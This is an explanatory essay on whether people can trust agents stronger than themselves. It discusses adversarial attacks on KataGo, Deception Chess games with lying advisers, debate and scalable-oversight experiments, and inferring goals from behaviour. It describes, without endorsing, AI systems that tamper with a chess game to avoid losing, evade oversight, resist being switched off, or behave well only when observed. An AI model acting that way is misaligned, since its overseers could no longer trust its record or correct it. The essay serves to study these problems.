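KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, or adversary, played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games. While searching for a move, the adversary used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

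The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. In Go, either player may pass, and the game ends when both do. The adversary left some stones scattered in KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass too early, after which the computer rules gave KataGo no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games in which KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple ban on passing too early stopped this completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against KataGo with the ban in place.

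This program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to beat the best humans, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

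Amateurs can beat the adversary, though, because it plays Go badly. Under the Elo formula, its games against KataGo put it about 620 points above KataGo, but its games against amateurs put it below them, even though they are far weaker than KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because ratings put every player on a single scale, and here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

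One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

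KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the limits of such defences. They first attacked a May 2024 version of KataGo that had been trained on many more of these positions. A new adversary won 56 per cent of the time, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. They then ran nine rounds in which KataGo was trained to beat the latest adversary and the adversary was then trained to beat the new KataGo. The last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at the same level of search. Finally, to check whether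 KataGo's design was the cause, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained adversary.

The defences partly worked. One new adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little computation. But in 2024 none of their defences withstood an adversary trained specifically to beat it. They suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that produce more varied opponents.

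For someone relying on KataGo, its record is still an excellent guide if her opponents are people playing normally, but it is nearly worthless if one of them has a reason to look for a weakness and time to practise on a copy. More games against ordinary opponents would not make the record a better guide in that case.

### Were the moves unpredictable too?

These results test only the second half of Vingean uncertainty, the prediction about how the game will end. They don't test the first half, the difficulty of predicting the engine's moves, because a game record doesn't show which moves the opponent expected. Testing that directly would require asking players of different strengths to write down a guess before each of the engine's moves and comparing how often they were right. If Vinge's principle holds, weaker players should miss more of the moves, and even masters should miss some.

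The Jerusalem games offer some indirect evidence. Lichess scores each player's accuracy using a strong engine's analysis of the moves. Nobody who began a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The score measures how good a player's own moves were, not how well she foresaw Leela's. But the results support the earlier point that someone could agree with an engine on most moves and still lose to it because of the few others.

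The adversary in Go is a harder case, since it plays much worse than KataGo in general yet forecasts KataGo's replies well enough to beat it. Its forecasts are crude because the adversary treats KataGo as if it played straight from its network, without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues replaced these forecasts with a full simulation of KataGo, but this brought no improvement when KataGo examined 128 positions or fewer per move. None of this contradicts Vinge's principle, which allows for prediction with a machine's help. The human expert had no such help, but he only needed to know that KataGo would fail to save the ring, which didn't require foreseeing most of its moves.

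### What the rating takes for granted

Few agents have a record like a chess engine's. Chess players finish a game within hours, everyone agrees on the result, and the next game starts from the same position. A company that appoints a chief executive every five years would need a thousand years to collect 200 results, and people would still disagree about which appointments succeeded. Agents can also change while their records accumulate. Leela's million games come from several networks and at least two generations of hardware, so its average result doesn't describe any single version of the program.

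A rating reflects both how well an agent can play and what it is trying to do. In Jerusalem, Leela performed about 100 points better against titled players than overall. Kaufman attributes this to Leela's assumption that its opponent is good enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap. When the opening goes well for the human, Leela therefore often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. Part of the difference therefore comes from how readily Leela accepts draws, and a setting that made it accept fewer could change its rating without improving the moves it finds.

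An engine that lost every game on purpose would get the same low rating as one that cannot play. A high rating is harder to misread, because an agent is unlikely to win thousands of fair games without both the ability to play well and some tendency to use it. This holds only if the games are fair, and some language models have tampered with a chess game to avoid losing. Even a fair record covers only games the engine played for itself, and someone who asks it for advice needs to know whether it will choose moves as carefully for her.

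## Experiments with advisers stronger than the person they advise

Someone who takes advice from a stronger party usually has to act on it before she can tell whether it was good. Her decision is hardest when two advisers disagree and she has no opinion of her own. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over the other without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Experimenters have since put people and language models in the novice's place and had some of the advisers lie to them.

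### What a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a person who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric for a person who can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a novice is also badly placed to judge how well those statements support the conclusion. But the novice may learn something from how two experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point her rival raises, while the rival answers none of hers, she has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, and she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman gives less weight to quick and fluent answers, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

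The agreement of other experts is worth less than it seems if they copy one another. Suppose an expert X believes some hypothesis H, and the novice learns that Y believes it too. On Goldman's analysis, Y's belief adds to her evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's blind follower is certain to agree with the guru, right or wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80 per cent of the time in either case. A scientist who has run her own experiment does add evidence when she agrees with another expert, because she might have caught the expert's mistake. Credentials raise the same problem as the blind follower, since an institution awards them to people who have mastered what its own experts accept. A chess beginner advised by an engine would likewise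 learn very little by consulting a second copy of it.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can use that difference without knowing any oncology, though it helps her less if the whole field shares the same bias. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the experts may have interests that differ from hers, or when she cannot tell which of them do. He adds that a novice can lack good reason to trust an expert's sincerity without having good reason to distrust the expert.

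Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can score an expert's past answers without being able to work out the right answers herself, because a statement can be esoteric (beyond her ability to check) at one time and exoteric (within it) at another. Ordinary people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can still see that it works again after a mechanic has fixed it. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had to choose one remedy from thousands. Chess engines also earn their reputation through results that people can check without being able to find the moves themselves.

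Goldman admits that a novice often has no such record to consult. A juror, for example, cannot investigate how often each expert witness has been right before.

### Three advisers, two of them lying

In 2023, a chess player called Zane organised a test that Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, and described the first game in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and has three advisers, who are stronger than both players. One adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, but he doesn't know which is which. The advisers suggest moves and argue about them in a text chat, without help from a chess engine. Zane meant this to resemble a future in which people ask AI systems to help make AI safe but cannot follow the reasoning well enough to judge the help.

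Zane organised only two games:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 (US Chess Federation) | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | roughly 1500–1600 (US Chess Federation) | roughly 1900 (Chess.com) |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, a program nominally rated 1600 but probably worth 1200–1300 (US Chess Federation) | Komodo 10, nominally rated 1400 on Chess.com, also inflated |
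| Time used | about 2.5 of 3 hours | a little over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70 per cent confident that one of the liars was the honest one | named both liars |

If Zane's estimates of the ratings are right, Alex could have expected to score only about 0.09 against Komodo on his own, while one of his advisers could have expected about 0.85. His win suggests that he gained more from the good advice than he lost from the bad. However, Komodo played much worse than the liars had expected. It gave away material in the opening for no reason, and a few simple mistakes after move 25 made the rest easy for Alex.

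One of the liars, Aphyer, had planned to give almost entirely honest advice, build up trust and betray Alex late in the game. He did gain Alex's trust. On one move, when the other two advisers recommended the same thing, Aphyer mentioned an alternative in passing and Alex played it without asking anyone else about it. But Aphyer had counted on a long game. He thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the program had lasted another 15 moves.

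On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, wanted Alex to move his queen to a central square. Aphyer, who was trying to make Alex lose, thought this was clearly the best move, so he invented a worry that Black might trap the queen there and hinted that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex played a quieter move. They later checked the game with an engine and found that Black really could have trapped the queen. The lie had saved Alex from what might have been a decisive mistake, and had also made him trust Aphyer more. A much stronger adviser would be less likely to help anyone by accident in this way.

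On move 30, Zane, the honest adviser, suggested advancing a pawn to reach a simpler position that was easy to win. The move appeared to give something up, the others were suspicious, and Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better to withhold correct moves that looked like traps, but thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with him. A reader suggested a more open approach, in which the adviser names the move he thinks is best, admits that it looks suspicious, and offers a second choice that the player can accept without trusting him.

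Adam, the second liar, was easier to spot. On move 17 he proposed a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake. Later he kept recommending for several turns that the king move into the corner, which everyone else thought was a bad move. He explained afterwards that he could not back down. Since only one adviser was honest, an honest adviser would know that the other two were lying, so their criticism would give him no reason to change his mind, and he would not give much weight to a beginner's opinion either. Only a concrete refutation, a sequence of moves that punished the suggestion, could have persuaded him. The king move was bad for more general reasons, so Adam had to keep defending it.

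This is a problem for Goldman's idea of learning from how an argument goes. How an adviser responds to criticism is useful evidence only if honest and dishonest advisers respond differently, but under these rules both had reason to be stubborn. Adam also suspected that he had given himself away on move 7 with a bishop move that the engine later rated about as good as the one Alex chose.

### Judging the move or judging the adviser

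Alex said that he had mostly tried to evaluate the moves rather than test the advisers. He found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move was better than the alternatives than to come up with a good move himself, and he avoided positions that looked risky, however strongly the advisers recommended them. He counted it as a strong signal when all three agreed. He was right to, because one of the three was certain to be honest, so a unanimous recommendation always included the honest adviser's. This differs from the reason Goldman gives for trusting independent experts. Agreement between only two advisers was much weaker evidence, because they might be the two liars.

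*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, distinguishes two ways a novice can decide whom to believe when experts conflict. She can assess the question herself or assess how reliable the experts are. The article calls the first approach extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Yet Alex won by assessing the question himself, and he misjudged his advisers. He could do this because his advisers were only about 700 points stronger than he was, and he could follow many of their reasons.

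In the second game, Max was better at judging his advisers but worse at judging moves. On move 22 one of the liars, Blake, urged him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook at once, which let White capture his queen, and White checkmated him twelve moves later. Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had believed throughout that there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he picked out the other with 90 per cent confidence. This came too late to help him, and even if he had known during the game who was lying, he would still have had to choose a move from explanations he could barely follow.

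He also had trouble with chess notation. On move 15 the advisers suggested pushing one pawn and he pushed a different one, and he may have made a similar mistake on move 2. Zane regarded this as a flaw in the experiment. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who take advice from AI systems will also make basic slips, and that preventing them is part of a good adviser's job. Another replied that a beginner who keeps confusing the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so his defeat is weak evidence about deception. Both have a point, but the second matters more for interpreting the result. To measure the harm the liars did, Zane would have needed games in which equally confused beginners had only honest advisers.

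Zane thought that the liars in the second game had a larger advantage because the gap in skill was wider. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they relied on general principles instead, which made it harder for Conor to show that his principles applied and the liars' did not. This explanation is plausible, but two games cannot establish it, especially since the second had a different player, different advisers, a different opponent and confusion over notation. Even a long series of such games would leave some doubt about whether the liars caused a defeat, because the opponent was supposed to be stronger than the player anyway. A reader pointed out that a loss to someone the player could normally beat would be much better evidence that his advisers had misled him.

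Another reader proposed asking for advice on a single difficult move in each test. The player would then have only the explanations to judge by, whereas over a whole game he also gets a small track record of whose suggestions worked.

### An adviser who lies when nobody is listening

A track record can also mislead, even when every result is public and nobody has tampered with it. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 802 people in a pilot study and six further experiments. Participants acted as clients betting on a lottery that came up either black or white. Each of the 20 rounds had four steps.

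1. The client chooses one of two advisers to pick a ticket for her.
2. Both advisers see the same evidence about which colour is more likely. The client does not.
3. The chosen adviser picks her ticket, and she also sees what the other would have picked.
4. The winning colour appears, and she decides whom to choose next.

The experimenters programmed both advisers. One always reported the evidence truthfully. The other, the strategic adviser, did the same whenever the client had chosen it. When she had chosen its rival, it recommended the less likely colour with medium confidence if the evidence was weak, but told the truth if the evidence was strong, to avoid too many obvious errors.

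This strategy comes from an analysis of how clients tend to update their opinions of advisers. Suppose the client gives the two advisers weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, and follows whichever is higher. After each round she changes them by the rule

new w₁ = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the advisers gave to the colour that won. Say that the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2, and the evidence gives black a probability of 5/9. If both report 5/9, the weights stay the same whatever happens, and the ignored adviser remains ignored. If the ignored adviser instead declares that white is certain, it will be wrong five times in nine. But in the other four cases its weight rises to 0.2/(0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2), which is about 0.56, and the client switches. An ignored adviser with only one round left to win her over has nothing to lose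 by lying, and will succeed 44 per cent of the time.

The real clients behaved much as this analysis predicted. They became more likely to choose the strategic adviser over the rounds, and the trend was strongest when the evidence was weakest. In the first experiment after the pilot, the estimated effect of each round was 0.10 at the weakest of four levels of evidence and 0.03 at the strongest. When the researchers paid people a flat fee instead of rewarding them for correct bets, the preference remained at the weakest level but disappeared at the two strongest. The experiment with the greatest uncertainty had 45 participants and showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

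Groups did no better. The strategic adviser persuaded 30 groups of five who voted anonymously in a laboratory, 25 such groups online, and 50 pairs of people who discussed each choice and had to agree. Kurvers and colleagues had thought that talking face to face might help people see through the tactic, since discussion improves many other kinds of decision.

Clients were most likely to switch when they had just lost a bet and the other adviser had recommended the opposite colour. The other adviser would have been right, but that is little reason to switch when the evidence is weak, because losing is then mostly bad luck and 20 rounds are far too few to separate luck from skill. If the evidence favours one colour by 55 to 45, an adviser who contradicted it every time would still have the better record after 20 rounds about one time in four.

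The clients lost nothing by being deceived, because the strategic adviser, once chosen, gave the same advice as the honest one. They could expect to win equally often with either. The researchers deliberately designed the lottery this way, and they say that the clients did not behave irrationally. The experiments therefore show how an adviser can gain influence by lying, but not how much harm it would do afterwards. An adviser who competed honestly and began lying once chosen, as Aphyer planned to, would do far more harm.

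They also do not show that advisers usually behave like this. In earlier studies with human advisers, those the client ignored mostly exaggerated their confidence and seldom contradicted the evidence outright. Kurvers and colleagues suggest that people may care about self-image and long-term reputation as well as influence, but we can't assume this of a program trained only to be chosen.

### Debates in front of a weaker judge

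The clients in the lottery saw only recommendations, without reasons. In experiments on debate, two language models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one, with their arguments as the main evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the experimenters made the debaters more persuasive.

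This success came partly because the debaters could quote from the story and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. In Goldman's terms, this turned some esoteric statements into exoteric ones. A debater defending the wrong answer had to explain away passages that its opponent could show the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser told to defend either the right or the wrong answer. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy on every task. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had information the judge lacked, as with the stories. Results were mixed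 on the other tasks, where the judge could see the whole problem but had trouble solving it. The second situation is closer to Vingean uncertainty, since a chess beginner can already see the whole position and an adviser cannot show what follows from it by quoting.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the result changes as the gap between judge and adviser grows. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. They measured how well models of different general ability played each side in four games, and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed in steps, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which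 would then check the next.

For a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves finding a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, set in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They are estimates from fitted curves and depend on the rules of each game, so they don't give the chance of controlling any particular AI system. With the same gap in general ability, the overseer succeeds about five times as often in Debate as in Backdoor Code or Wargames, though it still fails nearly half the time in Debate. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't determine how well a truster can check a stronger agent.

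### When an explanation is evidence

Advisers have also become better at convincing people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. More persuasive advisers led to better judgements in the debate experiments, but the donations don't show whether the people who were persuaded learned anything true.

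An earlier study gives more reason for concern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another group of co-authors compared ways of making language models more persuasive about politics. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and different instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their statements less accurate.

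Goldman's test for agreement between experts can be adapted to explanations. A convincing explanation is evidence for a claim only if the adviser is more likely to produce one when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a beginner thinks a suggested move is equally likely to be good or bad, and her adviser can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of good moves and 30 per cent of bad ones. When she finds his case convincing, she should raise her probability that the move is good to 75 per cent, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A more persuasive adviser might make a convincing case for 99 per cent of good moves and 90 per cent of bad ones. He will sound convincing more often, but she should raise her probability only to about 52 per cent when he does. If he could argue equally well for any move, she should ignore how convincing he sounds.

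The explanation may feel just as compelling in both cases. To tell them apart, the beginner has to know how often the adviser could have convinced her of something false, which she cannot learn by rereading his argument. She could find out by testing him on questions whose answers she will learn later, but an adviser who recognised the tests might argue honestly only on those questions.

Some kinds of explanation make it harder to argue for a falsehood. If an adviser claims that a move wins a rook within three turns, the player can look for that on the board, but if he says only that it improves the position, she may have no way to tell that he is wrong. An opposing adviser also helps, provided he can find the flaw and explain it in terms the judge can check. Khan and colleagues' judges had both advantages, through the genuine quotations and the second debater. Max had an honest adviser to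 contradict the liars, but could seldom follow the lines of play that would have settled the argument.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply similar standards to AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. They propose that trust in such a system should depend on its demonstrated competence, on whether people can show its claims to be false, and on habits of good reasoning. They also call for technical records of where its information came from. They do not present an experiment showing that people could enforce these requirements against a much more capable system, and they warn that human review of AI systems' work may become obsolete.

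Even a complete check of an explanation shows only that the claim is true, not why the adviser chose to make it. With enough time, Alex could have worked out that Black might trap his queen. He would then have had good reason to believe Aphyer's warning, but he would have been mistaken to treat that as a reason to trust Aphyer.

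## Why behaviour alone leaves an agent's goal undetermined

A hostile adviser like Aphyer can give true advice, so someone deciding whether to trust an agent might prefer to look at the results of its actions. If actions she cannot understand keep leading to the same result, she may conclude that the agent wants that result.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and a chess computer is his best-known example. It is much easier to predict the computer by supposing that it knows the position, wants to win and will choose its moves accordingly than by studying its program or the physics of its circuits. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Dennett thinks people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. The system needn't have anything like human thoughts.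 Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

A beginner who takes the stance toward a much stronger engine can predict the result of a game but not the engine's moves, and she can predict the result only if she is right that the engine's goal is to win.

### Working back from actions to goals

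Inverse planning turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The observer works out what a sensible person would do for each goal he might have, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is, given what he did. Suppose she thinks a stranger is equally likely to be walking to the library or the café, and that he takes the shorter way to his destination nine times in ten. If he turns left at a fork, which is the shorter way to the library and the longer way to the café, her probability that he is going to the library rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people interpret one another in roughly this way, and their model matched people's judgements about figures moving through simple mazes.

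Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had posed a similar problem for computers in 2000, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to earn a high total. Ng and Russell started from an expert's behaviour and asked what reward function the expert was pursuing. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find rewards from which a machine could learn to do a job well. A reward function is often much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces. "Get there quickly without hitting anyone" is shorter than a list of every turn of the steering wheel, and it still applies on a road the driver has never seen.

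Behaviour never determines a single reward function, however. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any expert's behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies the method to language models, notes that infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the function under which the expert's actions outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods allow for an imperfect expert, assuming only that better actions are more likely.

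Arbital suggests a way to infer the goals of an agent whose actions are too clever to follow. If a short description covers the consequences of the agent's past actions, the outcome described is probably one of its goals, and an observer can expect the agent to keep producing it. For example, "it won" describes nearly all of a strong chess engine's games.

### One game with four explanations

All these methods assume that the agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the policy (what the agent does in each situation) and has to recover both R and p from it.

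A short game shows the difficulty. Four coins lie on a table, two players take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last coin wins. An agent moves first and takes one coin. Its opponent takes one or two of the remaining three, and the agent takes whatever is left and wins. It plays this way every time. At least four explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
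| to win | it picks the best move for its goal |
| to lose | it picks the worst move for its goal |
| nothing | it follows fixed instructions, whatever its goal |
| to make exactly these moves, for their own sake | it picks whichever move it likes best at the time |

The agent that wants to lose has the goal −R, and is perfectly incompetent. It understands the game as well as an expert does, but always acts against its own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for a planner that treats every goal as its opposite. Then

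(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two reversals cancel. The agent that follows fixed instructions shows something more general. Since its planner ignores the goal, any reward function at all fits its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not help to identify its goal. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

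1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can generate it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. "It follows these instructions and wants nothing" adds very little to that program, so it is among the simplest explanations.
3. "It wants the opposite and plans backwards" adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so the two are about equally simple.

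Deep Blue's search program can generate a list of instructions for chess. Only the length of that program counts, even though the list written out would be far longer than "it tries to win".

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit it to languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a goal. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate bias from preference in every such case, and their behaviour does not show how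 to do that.

Even if two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, it can matter which is true, because goals have uses other than prediction. Physics is different, according to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, because two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful. Suppose someone repairs the planner of the agent that wants to lose the coin game. It will start losing, while the same repair would leave the agent that wants to win unchanged. Someone who tried to help the agent would also need to know its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to such a helper. If it has no information about the other party's goal, then whatever it does, there is some goal for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

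### What knowledge of competence settles

Most people would dismiss the perfectly incompetent agent at once, and they have reasons to. Deep Blue's programmers knew from its code that it picked the moves it rated highest for winning. Even without the code, it would be strange to build a machine that understood chess so well and used that understanding against its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's goals successfully. They conclude that people do this by relying on shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour alone.

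A record of wins at the coin game therefore doesn't show that an agent is competent, because the agent that wants to lose has the same record. The truster needs other evidence, which she could get by reading the agent's code or testing it on tasks where she already knows what it wants.

Even once she knows that the agent is competent, many goals may still fit its behaviour. A competent player of the coin game may want to win, or may only want the prize that goes to the winner. She could find out which by offering the prize to the loser instead. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can identify its goal, apart from differences of scale that don't affect its choices. But the observer has to be able to design those environments, and the agent has to pursue the same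 goal in all of them.

The agent's beliefs create a further difficulty, even when its goal is known. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how often two treatments, here called A and B, help the patients in its care. It prescribes B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only some of the original patients had. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit everything the AI has seen:

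| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, on either account | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, on one account | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Patients on the second drug, on the other account | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An observer who knows that the AI wants to help as many patients as possible still can't tell which treatment it will choose, because she doesn't know which account it believes. Bellot and colleagues prove when she can rule out a treatment. Ruling one out is easier if the new conditions were already common among the original patients. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, she can't rule out any treatment.

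They also show how much less the observer can infer when the AI has its own idea of health. They measure its preference for B over A on a scale from −1 to 1, and the observer can rule out A only if she can show that the preference is above 0. If she knows the goal exactly, she can show that the preference is at least −0.4. If she knows only that the AI agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when the hospital's measure counts a patient as healthy, this lower bound falls to −0.64. If she knows of no connection between the two measures, it falls to −1, and she has learned nothing from her observations about what the AI will do.

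### When a move looks like a mistake

To use inverse planning, the observer has to know what a competent agent would do to pursue each possible goal. She can work this out for a man walking to the library, but Vinge's principle implies that she often can't for a chess engine much stronger than she is. In those cases she lacks the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a beginner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a chess engine is trying to win and a 10 per cent chance that someone has set it to lose. The engine then gives away a knight for no reason she can see. She thinks an engine trying to win would do this in 2 per cent of positions, and one trying to lose in 20 per cent. Her probability that it is trying to win should fall to 47 per cent. A grandmaster watching the same game might see that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, and become more confident that the engine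 is trying to win. The beginner has to wait for the result, which does little harm in chess but may do serious harm elsewhere.

The sacrifice could also be an ordinary mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. One could add that the rival may not like cheese.

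Arbital describes an ideal agent that never makes a mistake its observer could predict. If such an agent makes a move that looks like a predictable mistake, the observer has to explain it by a deeper plan or a different goal. Real agents do make predictable mistakes. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win while the adversary surrounded its stones, and an observer who credited it with a deeper plan would have been wrong.

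Repeated mistakes are especially misleading. Methods that allow for random errors rely on those errors cancelling out over time, but many human errors are in the same direction every time. A commuter who always underestimates the traffic is late every day, and someone using a method that allows only for random errors may conclude that she prefers to be late.

### Steps that suit almost any goal

Some actions reveal little about an agent's goal, even to an observer who understands the actions perfectly. A person who wants to found a hospital and one who wants to start a war will both need money, allies and information. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea for AI systems, which might acquire computing power or avoid being switched off in pursuit of almost any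 final goal.

The argument does not apply to every program. Arbital points out that a system would resist an off switch for this reason only if it knew that it was a computer with an off switch, understood that being off would make it less likely to reach its goals, and chose its actions by working back from those goals. A program that only plays noughts and crosses, for example, does not have this knowledge.

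Where the argument does apply, an agent's early steps are the least informative about its goal. Suppose a man withdraws some cash, fills his tank and drives out of a valley that has only one road. If he would do this 95 per cent of the time whether he was going to the coast or the capital, seeing him do it does not change the odds between the two. The odds change when he reaches a junction and has to turn away from one destination to approach the other. An observer who wants to stop one of the journeys learns which one the man is making only when the man is already partway there. Arbital accordingly notes that one may be surer of a very capable agent's strategies than of its goals.

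One of these convergent strategies removes evidence about the goal. An agent may realise that people expect certain behaviour and will change its goals or shut it down if they learn that it plans something else. It then has a reason to behave as they expect, whatever its goal is.

### A thousand good episodes

Suppose a truster watches an AI agent complete 1,000 tasks, and it behaves well in all of them. Before she began, she considered three possibilities:

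| Kind of agent | Probability before | Chance of 1,000 good episodes | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal: shares her goal and always behaves well | 90% | 1 | 98.9% |
| Careless: fails in 1 per cent of episodes, watched or not | 9% | 0.00004 | under 0.001% |
| Two-faced: behaves well only when observed | 1% | 1 | 1.1% |

The record practically rules out the careless agent, which had only a 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, chance of producing it. But the loyal and two-faced agents were equally certain to produce it, so the odds between them are still 90 to 1, and another million observed episodes would not change them. The two-faced agent has even become a little more probable, because nearly ruling out the careless agent raises the probability of both the others.

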